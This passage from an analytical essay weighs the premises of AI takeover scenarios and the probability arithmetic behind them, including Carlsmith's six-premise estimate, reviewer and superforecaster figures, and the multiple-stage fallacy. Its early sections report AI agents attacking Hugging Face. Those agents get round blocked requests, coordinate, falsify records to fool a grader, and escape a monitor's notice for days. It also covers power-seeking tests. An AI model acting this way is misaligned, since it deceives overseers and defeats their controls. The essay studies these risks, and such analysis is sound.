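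AI's ability to correct its own errors is also uneven. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed recovering from basic errors in long workflows among AI's weaknesses. Five months later, agents attacking Hugging Face found ways around many rejected requests and blocked connections. But some spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist, and none of their retries corrected this basic error.

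Retrying a step helps only if the agent can sometimes do it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The model would always complete a 20-step plan if every step came from the first group, but a single step from the second group would always stop it unless it could find a substitute.

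Large numbers of agents can help with such a step, because only one of them has to find a method that works. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found a way to extract files and hundreds were soon using it. But copies of one model share blind spots, and hundreds of agents produce far more activity for a defender to notice.

Tests of individual skills also tend to provide things that an AI attempting a takeover would have to obtain in additional steps. An agent tested on copying software may start with a working computer, and an agent tested on persuasion starts with someone who has agreed to talk.

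### When a failed test means little

Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because the test may be flawed or the model may have failed by chance. Before the attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. If many of those tasks have no solution, the failures don't show how good the models are at hacking. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will also fail ten in a row about 6% of the time.

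A low score can understate a model's skill if the model lacked good tools or enough time. METR therefore uses a small practice set to choose the software around each model, and checks whether the model had enough computing budget. A model that recognises it is being tested might also choose to score low.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models a total of 2,800 tasks as computer administrators and looked for power-seeking, such as an agent giving itself access it didn't need. The corrected rates were between 0 and about 5%. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the benchmark detected it every time. The low rates therefore reflect how inclined the models were to seek power under those conditions, and are poor evidence that they were unable to.

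The Hugging Face attack also shows that scoring agents separately can't measure what a thousand of them could do together. ExploitGym scores wouldn't have revealed the attack either, because the attack didn't raise them.

A failed test is some evidence of a weakness in a model when the testers tried hard to get a success. METR's staff had no reason to prefer useless evaluation designs, so the models' failure to produce a useful one is fair evidence that they had this weakness in late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about models released a year later.

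### What this does to each premise

AI agents have broken into a real company, Hugging Face, so critics can no longer reasonably call that implausible. The agents benefited from exposed logins, and Hugging Face doesn't have the security of a military command. But the break-in was harder than hacking a few servers, which is all Karnofsky's escaped AI needs to do to get started. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that an AI could defeat everyone's security at once.

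Coordination also looks more plausible than it did when Karnofsky could point to little more than email. Hundreds of agents have since found their own way to communicate, divided up the work and persuaded some agents in the group to sacrifice their own results. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, and the rest were copies of another model from the same company. They also had similar tasks and a shared interest in cheating. No one has tested whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate against people.

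The evidence on concealment is mixed. Agents went unnoticed inside OpenAI for days, but a monitor the company already had would probably have caught them. They worked hard to falsify their own records, about 7% of which contained small false entries. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated grader, so the incident doesn't show how well they would hide from people looking for them. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, adds that it might be the last one people get. An AI that hid better would give less warning.

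AI has out-argued skilled debaters in experiments, but in AISI's case it failed to persuade a wary expert. The two results are compatible, because accepting malicious code is a much more serious step for a maintainer than moving a slider on a survey. It is now easy to believe that an AI could recruit a few careless people, but not that it could reliably win over people trained to distrust it.

Cotra's story and the later parts of Sable's depend on AI improving itself. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic gives that assumption some support, though people were still directing most of the research. The models' poor judgement on open-ended tasks also gives critics a specific reason to doubt that AI could soon run the whole process, or plan a campaign lasting years, without people.

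Similarly, AI can often do the individual steps of replication, but nobody has shown that it can keep running for months on machines whose owners want to regain control of them. In both incidents, the models ran on their testers' computers, and the testers could end the runs once they knew what was happening.

None of this evidence bears on the physical premises. No agent in either incident had to repair a chip, run a power station or keep anything that people had decided to take away. The trial with laboratory beginners didn't test whether an AI could direct a workforce. A critic who doubts that AI could do without human labour, or keep control of people who resist, can accept all of this evidence without changing that view.

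## Multiplying the probabilities of the steps

Tests can make one step of a takeover look more or less likely, but a reader who wants a probability for the whole thing has to combine the steps. The chain rule shows how. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose A is an escaped AI getting money, B is the AI hiring people, and C is the police not noticing. Having money makes hiring easier, so P(B given A) is higher than P(B). But earlier success can also make a later step harder. An AI that has stolen a large sum and hired fifty people has left much more evidence for the police to find, so C may be less likely given A and B than it would be for an AI that had done nothing.

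A reader can estimate the steps in any order, as long as she judges each one assuming that the steps before it have succeeded. She could start with the police, then judge the money and the hiring, and the product should be the same. If she gets 0.05 in one order and 0.20 in another, some of her estimates contradict each other.

### How fast a long chain shrinks

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
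|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |

Two people can agree that every step of a ten-step plan is likely and still disagree greatly about the plan's chance of success. If one assigns each step a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns 0.7, the products are about 0.35 and 0.03, a twelvefold difference. Little of the evidence about takeover is precise enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.7 for a single step, so the product of a long chain is much less certain than it looks.

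### Capabilities with a shared cause

Suppose a takeover needs an AI to be very good at hacking, persuasion and long-range planning, and a reader gives each capability a 0.3 chance of reaching the necessary level by some date. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them reach it is 0.3³, or 0.027.

Now suppose the three capabilities share a cause. There is a 0.3 chance that someone builds a broadly capable AI, which would have each capability with probability 0.9. Otherwise AI remains uneven, and each capability has a probability of only about 0.043. Each capability still has an overall probability of 0.3, because 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.043 is about 0.30. But the chance of having all three is 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.043³, or about 0.22, which is about eight times as high as before.

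The chain rule gives the same answer if the reader conditions the probability of each ability on the earlier ones. Learning that an AI has the hacking ability raises the chance that it is broadly capable from 0.3 to 0.9, so the chance that it also has the persuasive ability rises to 0.81. Given both abilities, the chance that it has the planning ability is 0.90. Multiplying these by the 0.3 chance of the hacking ability gives 0.3 × 0.81 × 0.90, which is again about 0.22.

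When any one capability would be enough, a shared cause lowers the chance of success instead of raising it. If the three were independent, the chance of having at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. With the shared cause it is only 0.39, because the capabilities tend to be present or absent together. A defender who says that AI abilities tend to occur together can therefore claim a higher probability for plans that need several of them, but can't also count each ability as an independent chance of success.

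### Do AI abilities arrive together?

Researchers have looked for a shared cause in the results of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. A correlation of 1 means that models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's ability in one field is a fairly good guide to its ability in another.

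Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks using 96 model configurations (some were the same model at different settings). A single combined score accounted for 79.4% of the variation in results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models to one factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual figure for human mental tests as 40–60%.

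This agreement is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when a benchmark covers models released years apart. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be confident that it fell at all. Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. It explained only 64% among four later models, many of which specialised in reasoning, but four models are far too few to establish a trend.

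There are also signs of smaller, separate abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second pattern, barely distinguishable from noise, in which models are good at acting as agents but bad at vision and mathematics. Zhu found that several factors predicted scores on work-related benchmarks slightly better than one overall score did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%, though another family of statistical methods gave the opposite result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) concludes that one number predicts a model's scores well but can't fully describe what the model can do.

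Physical skills matter more to the dispute over takeover, but the evidence about them is weaker. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined twelve benchmarks meant to measure understanding of the physical world. The main factor behind them correlated at 0.952 with general ability. This could mean that physical understanding comes with general intelligence, or that the benchmarks mostly measure general skill with images and text. In either case, a high score doesn't show that a model could repair a robot.

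Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that capabilities reach the necessary levels at the same time. Suppose every new model is better than the last at both hacking and controlling robots, so tests of the two skills rank the models identically. Hacking could still reach the level a takeover needs in 2028, and robot control in 2040. People would then have twelve years to respond to AI that was good enough at hacking but not at controlling robots.

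Researchers could get better evidence by setting a demanding level for each capability in advance and recording when AI first reaches it. If hacking, persuasion, planning and robot control all reached that level within a year, that would support treating them as linked. METR's finding that models are worse at work requiring judgement than at coding already suggests that some abilities lag behind others. For now, the benchmarks give good reason not to treat AI's purely mental abilities as independent, but much less reason to assume that robots, money or obedient workers will arrive with them.

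### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. With a 50% chance at every stage, the chance of passing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online account of an argument by Yudkowsky, prediction markets then gave Trump a 75% chance, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

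Yudkowsky objects that dividing almost any outcome into enough stages can make it look improbable, even if it goes on to happen. He calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and says it goes wrong because people condition poorly on earlier stages, are reluctant to give extreme probabilities and overlook other routes to the outcome.

He suspects that Silver conditioned too little, picturing the Trump of 2015 entering the final stages instead of a Trump who had just won the first four. Forecasters who know the chain rule can still make this mistake, because people revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. In the example of the three capabilities, a reader has to raise her estimate for persuasion from 0.3 to 0.81 after merely supposing that the AI can hack.

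In Silver's case, correcting the last two stages makes less difference. Replacing his 25% with the markets' 75% raises the original forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%, which still makes Trump unlikely to win. Silver may have made the same error in the earlier stages. The markets' 75% also reflected seven months of news that he didn't have in August, so it isn't exactly what he should have assumed then. Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable at the time.

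The reluctance to give extreme probabilities distorts the total more as the list of steps gets longer. A forecaster who never goes above 0.8 can't give a ten-step plan more than 0.11, however easy the steps are. If she splits a step with a probability of 0.8 into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 0.89. If she gives each part 0.8 instead, the probability of the whole step drops to 0.64, though she has learned nothing new. A critic who wants a low total therefore has a reason to keep adding steps.

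However, the same reluctance can make a takeover look too likely. If a step has a true chance of 0.001 and a cautious reader gives it 0.1, the product is a hundred times too high. This would matter if, for example, the microscopic factories in Yudkowsky's sketch were close to physically impossible.

Silver's list also omitted routes. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so he never needed to pass the sixth stage. In a takeover estimate, the size of this error depends on how narrowly the writer words the steps. "The AI builds microscopic factories" excludes most routes, while "the AI gains control of enough machines or workers" excludes few. One forum author argues that most routes to catastrophe pass through nearly all of Carlsmith's six premises, and that poor conditioning is the bigger problem.

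### A defence of step-by-step estimates

Yudkowsky's other example was a blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. The blogger, jefftk, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He says that he did make each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, and that he knew of no other route with a significant chance. He also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had been high enough. He admits that it is hard to imagine earlier successes as vividly as if they had happened. His first version also contained so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

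He defends the general method by pointing to businesses, which often predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage of a purchase. If 20% of visitors to a website put something in their basket, and half of those pay, the shop can expect 10% of visitors to buy. This works well because the shop can measure each conditional probability by counting the people who reach each stage. Nobody can do this for the stages of an AI takeover, so the probabilities have to be imagined. The comparison supports multiplying good figures, but it doesn't show that people can produce good figures by imagination.

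jefftk also points out that Yudkowsky gave only two examples of the method failing, and asks for more cases on either side. One of the two was his own estimate, which nobody has shown to be wrong. So the examples explain how a step-by-step estimate can come out too low, but they are poor evidence that such estimates usually do.

### Starting from survival

Soares argues that critics have the structure backwards, because survival requires several things to all go right, while any one failure is enough for disaster. For example, researchers have to solve hard technical problems, and companies and governments have to act sensibly. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%.

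This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy applied to survival, an objection that Soares anticipates. He agrees that the requirements are correlated, and thinks the main shared cause is humanity's competence. Adding more requirements therefore can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. Suppose survival has five requirements, each with a 0.3 chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is about 0.002. But if there is a 10% chance that humanity is much more competent than he thinks and would meet each requirement with probability 0.9, the chance of meeting all five is at least 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.06.

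Ruin can be disjunctive, meaning that any of several failures would cause it, without being likely. Survival can be disjunctive too. If an AI needs money, workers and secrecy to take over, people survive if it fails to get any one of them. Soares's case that survival requires many things to go right depends partly on his assumption that an AI with the wrong aims would win. A commenter objected that he treated this as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Critics such as Fodor dispute this assumption about capability. If hostile AIs have only a 0.4 chance of being able to win, the risk of takeover can't exceed 0.4, even if every other step is certain.

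MIRI applies the same reasoning to AI's scientific ability. An AI could overtake human scientists by being faster, by being better at mathematics or by running on more hardware, and any one of these might be enough. It would stay level with them only if none of these gave it a decisive advantage. This is a reasonable argument that AI won't stop at exactly human level in science, but an AI with all three advantages might still lack other things a takeover requires, such as electricity.

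Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, suggests a more practical approach, which is to start from a state in which people are safe and ask how likely the world is to reach it. He compares the future of AI to a strategy board game, where players look for positions from which they are confident of winning. In one safe state, the major developers have agreed to slow down, and people use weaker, trustworthy AIs to stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

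Lifland thinks Carlsmith's approach leads readers to consider whether a single AI system would take over, although lasting safety requires that nobody releases a system that would. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a hostile AI. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases a hostile AI is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If all 20 use the same safety methods, which either work for everyone or fail for everyone, the chance is only 5%. To take over, a released AI would still have to defeat people and any AIs on their side.

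Carlsmith replied that starting from a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse obedient AIs. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody releases an AI that disempowers humanity. Lifland accepted that his approach might make the project harder, but still wanted estimates from both starting points. Using both seems right, because a long list of conditions for safety can make survival look too unlikely, just as a long list of steps can make takeover look too unlikely.

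### How a list changes a judgement

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. When people compare A with its alternative B, the probability they give to A is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Breaking a description into specific possibilities usually increases its total support.

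Suppose a reader's support for "the AI takes over" and for "the AI fails" is 5 each, so she gives takeover a 50% probability. Someone then replaces "the AI fails" with "it runs out of money, or a helper talks, or it fails in some other way", and her support for these adds up to 10. Her estimate for takeover drops to 5/15, or 33%, even though the evidence about AI hasn't changed. If the person had instead listed several routes to takeover and this had doubled her support for that side, her estimate would have risen to 67% on the same evidence.

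Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors and medical students. They described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two named illnesses and for "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The other half were given three more illnesses by name. Their probabilities for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%, although these options covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

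In another experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. The doctors gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the alternatives that nobody had spelled out. When there were only two outcomes, the estimates added up to 99%. Some medical students in Toronto gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and others gave him a 21% chance of dying during it.

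The doctors in these experiments were judging alternatives, while Yudkowsky's complaint is about lists of steps. But each step is a place where a plan can fail, so the theory predicts that listing steps will make failure seem more likely. Listing routes to takeover should make takeover seem more likely. If a reader gives each of ten independent routes a 10% chance because 3% feels too confident, the chance that at least one works is 65%. At 3% each, it would be 26%. This kind of error is harder to notice when defenders say only that there are many routes and give no figures.

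The experiments don't show that a short description gives the right answer. A doctor who hears "none of the above" may forget about appendicitis. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend listing more possibilities, but on both sides and at a similar level of detail. A reader who lists eight ways an AI takeover could fail should also list the ways the AI could recover from each failure or do without the failed step.

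### Comparing three estimates

One way to catch these errors is to estimate the probability of the same event over the same period in three ways, directly, by steps, and by routes, and then explain why the answers differ. The direct estimate should come first, so that listing the steps or routes doesn't influence it.

Suppose a reader is estimating the chance that AIs will be able to take over within 20 years if they try. Her direct estimate is 0.15. She then lists four steps and gives 0.6 to getting resources, 0.5 to getting labour, 0.4 to overcoming opponents and 0.5 to keeping control. Multiplying these gives 0.06. She also lists three routes and gives 0.05 to an attack by one escaped AI, 0.15 to an uprising by many AIs and 0.20 to people gradually handing over control. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 0.35.

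Her estimates range from 0.06 to 0.35, so she looks for the reasons for the gap. She had judged the four steps separately. An AI that already has resources and workers is probably a strong one, so she raises labour to 0.7, overcoming opponents to 0.6 and keeping control to 0.6. The product becomes 0.15. She had also imagined all three routes in a highly automated economy, and she thinks none of them would have much chance without one. She gives that economy a 0.5 chance of existing in time, which reduces the total for the routes to about 0.18.

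She shouldn't keep adjusting the figures until they match, because that would only reproduce her first guess. She should change a figure only for a reason she would also have accepted if it had moved the total the other way. If she still had 0.06 from the steps and 0.35 from the routes after checking everything, she should report that range and say which assumptions she couldn't settle.

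## How disagreement about the steps changes risk estimates

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities together. Twelve reviewers later gave their own probabilities, as did a group of superforecasters (people selected for a strong record on short-range forecasting questions). Comparing these estimates shows how much of the disagreement about risk is about what AI could do.

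### Carlsmith's figures

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build, at a reasonable cost, AIs that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: AIs that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than AIs that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
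| High-impact failures: some of these AIs seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doubts the incentives premise mainly because groups of specialised systems might do most work without any of them planning like an agent. On alignment difficulty, he thinks it would be very hard to build an AI that wouldn't seek power in any situation, but it might be much easier to build one that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and smaller failures to give people some warning before one that does a trillion dollars of damage.

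His main reason for doubting the disempowerment premise is that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than the end of human control. But if AIs had done that much damage, people would already have failed to prevent several earlier mistakes.

He warns readers not to put much weight on the 5%. His own estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and putting low or high figures on every premise gave totals from about 1% to 40%. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

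In May 2022, Joe Carlsmith raised his overall risk estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new probabilities for the individual premises. If he had changed only the probability of disempowerment, it would have had to rise from 40% to at least 78%.

### Where the reviewers disagree

The reviewers included Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Soares, the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel, and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The table gives figures for nine of the twelve reviewers, ordered by how likely they thought disempowerment was if the earlier premises held.

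| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Overall risk by 2070 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% | Very capable AI may come by about 2030; people may get no useful warning and would respond badly |
| Anonymous | 80% | 90% | 2% | Early failures would teach people to prevent a trillion-dollar one |
| Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% | Many developers could release a dangerous AI, and incentives to build one are strong |
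| Wallace | 30% | 75% | 2% | Such AI is probably further off; building it may require understanding its goals |
| Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 12% | Much depends on the balance between trustworthy and hostile AIs, and on human advantages other than intelligence |
| Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% | People may well avoid high-impact failures |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% | Such AI is further off; developers may find it easy to select AIs that don't seek power |
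| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% | Rival AIs, security and control over chips would keep a hostile AI in check |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | The case that AIs would seek power needs more support; disempowerment probably wouldn't be permanent |

Soares estimated disempowerment together with other steps. Assuming that people could build such powerful AIs and that safe ones were much harder to build, he gave a 95% chance that people would deploy unsafe ones and that this would end in an existential catastrophe. He put the overall risk by 2070 above 77%.

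If Carlsmith's other five figures stay the same, replacing his figure for the disempowerment premise with Kokotajlo's 95% raises the total from 5% to about 12%. A figure of 5% lowers the total to about 0.6%, and Thorstad's 0.5% lowers it to about 0.06%. The highest of these totals is about 190 times the lowest. But even a figure of 100% would raise the total only to 13%, far below Kokotajlo's total of 65%.

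Carlsmith also gives alignment difficulty 40%, so replacing either 40% figure with the same number would change his total by the same amount. The anonymous reviewer's 80% would raise the total to about 10%, and Thorstad's 0.1% would lower it to about 0.013%.

Thorstad's overall figure is roughly 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. His answer on alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 400 and his answer on disempowerment for a factor of 80. His low total therefore depends more on doubting that AIs would seek power than on doubting that they would win. With Kokotajlo it is the other way round. His disempowerment figure is 2.4 times Carlsmith's and his alignment figure 1.9 times. (His six figures multiply to only 44%, well below his stated 65%. He is one of the reviewers who suspect that multiplying many steps makes the total too low.)

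Excluding Thorstad, the reviewers in the table assign probabilities of 20% to 95% to disempowerment and 15% to 80% to alignment difficulty, about a fivefold range for each. The reviewers disagree more about two other premises, timelines (10% to 90%) and high-impact failures (10% to 95%).

The timelines step is also a claim about capability, namely that AIs will reach a certain level by a certain date. Wallace thinks disempowerment is fairly likely if the earlier steps happen, but his total is about 2%, largely because he gives timelines 10%. With Carlsmith's 65% for timelines, his total would be about 11%. The anonymous reviewer gives both timelines and disempowerment 90% but still has a total of 2%, because they expect people to prevent the high-impact failures. A low total therefore doesn't show that someone thinks AI would be too weak to take over.

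### Ability and response in one figure

Disempowerment depends on both how capable the AIs are and how people respond, and a single percentage doesn't show what a reader believes about each. Suppose a strong human response would always stop the AIs, and a weak one would stop them only if they lacked some ability. One reader gives a 50% chance that the AIs could beat a weak response and an 80% chance that the response would be weak. Another reader puts these chances at 80% and 50%. Both estimate a 40% risk of disempowerment. If a demonstration then convinced both that AIs could certainly beat a weak response, the first reader's estimate would rise to 80% and the second's only to 50%.

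Aschenbrenner's 20% mostly reflects his judgement of how society would respond to a hostile AI. He compares such an AI to Amazon, which has great power and its own goals but which society still keeps more or less in line. He accepts that people would lose to a very advanced AI that appeared suddenly in a world like today's, but he expects such an AI to arrive among many other capable ones. He thinks it would then have to deceive people for many years, until every major military had put it or something very like it in charge, which he finds implausible. Carlsmith doesn't assume such a long deception. He replies that AIs might take much of their power without anyone handing it over. An AI that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money might never be caught, and would become one more of the many problems the world lives with.

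They also disagree about what a frightening failure would lead to. Aschenbrenner imagines that people would shut the AI down, agree to stop building systems like it, and use narrower AIs to work out how to make such systems safe. Carlsmith replies that the AI would have to be dangerous enough to persuade the whole world to halt a very profitable industry, yet too weak to win. There may not be many AIs between those two levels. Soares makes the same point.

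This disagreement is partly about capability and partly about politics. If AI became frightening well before it became unbeatable, people would have more chances to respond. Better tests of AI could narrow the disagreement about the size of that gap, but they wouldn't show whether governments would use the time.

### The superforecasters' answers

The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts, to review Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, paid for the study. The superforecasters first answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform with other superforecasters, and everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. The table gives medians for both rounds.

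| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of these figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall risk, estimated directly | About 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

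The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their figures for the first four imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is close to Carlsmith's 14%. The estimates differ much more for disempowerment, where their figures imply about 0.5% and his imply 5.4%. The typical superforecaster in this study expected very capable AI and took the danger of a disaster seriously, but thought people would almost certainly recover.

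Medians hide a lot of variation, though. In 2022 individual answers on disempowerment ranged from 0% to 70%.

Their direct estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. They may not have properly conditioned each step on the earlier ones, but multiplying medians can also produce such a gap. Suppose three people judge two steps, and their answers are 20% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 90% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying these gives 4%. But two of the three people's own answers multiply to 18%, so the median total is 18%. Multiplying medians can also overstate the total. Before the discussion, the product of the superforecasters' medians was three times their median direct estimate.

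Some forecasters gave probabilities for the six premises that multiply to much less than their overall risk estimates. One forecaster's multiply to 0.4%, against an overall estimate of 15%, and another's multiply to less than 0.01%, against 5%. These cases fit the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy better than the medians do, but they aren't necessarily contradictions, because the overall estimates may include catastrophes that don't depend on all six premises.

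The superforecasters gave a higher estimate on a separate question. Assuming that AGI existed by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, which makes the combined probability about 2.4%. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because this question covers 130 more years than the six premises do and includes catastrophes that happen in any way. The higher estimate may mean that the superforecasters think most of the danger comes after 2070, or that people give higher answers when a question isn't broken into steps. The study provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

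Their 40% for AGI is also hard to reconcile with the 80% they gave to timelines. The definitions differ, since an AI could be excellent at the tasks that bring power without being generally intelligent, but Carlsmith wonders whether this difference justifies such a large gap.

### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

Carlsmith read the superforecasters' written arguments and didn't find them very persuasive. He was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. Finally, he thinks it is largely an ethical question whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and a good forecasting record gives no special authority on ethics.

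The last reason is sound, but the catastrophe premise accounts for only a small part of the gap. If the superforecasters had given it 95%, as Carlsmith did, the product of their figures would rise from 0.2% to about 0.5%, which is still a tenth of his estimate.

His first reason is weaker, and he acknowledges the problem. Two people can accept the same considerations but weight them differently, and good forecasters may be better at choosing weights than at explaining them. Weak written arguments are therefore only limited evidence that the forecasts are wrong. He also accepts that higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so lower ones should make him less confident, and he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

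Both sides may have been selected for their opinions. Carlsmith says most of the people he talks to about these questions are unusually worried about AI, and that this probably affects his judgement in ways he can't fully correct. The superforecasters' training may bias them in the opposite direction, because they earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little to change is usually a good policy.

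### Two months of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a large tournament on threats to humanity. Experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about AI, perhaps just because they hadn't talked enough. One participant later complained that there was hardly any arguing in his part of the tournament.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the institute's second attempt. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", events that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours.

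The median concerned participant started at a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and finished at 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate did not cause all of the small drop among concerned participants. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

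The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. It also wasn't about whether AI would overtake people at mental work, since both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The groups disagreed about what would follow. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The groups also differed over how soon AI would be far beyond humans in every relevant field, how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. That last question mattered a great deal because catastrophe was defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million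 years, so a takeover that left people alive and prosperous wouldn't have counted.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a broader range of bad outcomes. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A critic who says that takeover is implausible this century may therefore mean that it will take much longer, not that it could never happen.

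Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many logical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which used software to map arguments about AI on a popular podcast, likewise found that the two sides disagree mainly about causes and predictions and much less about morality.

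### What would change people's minds

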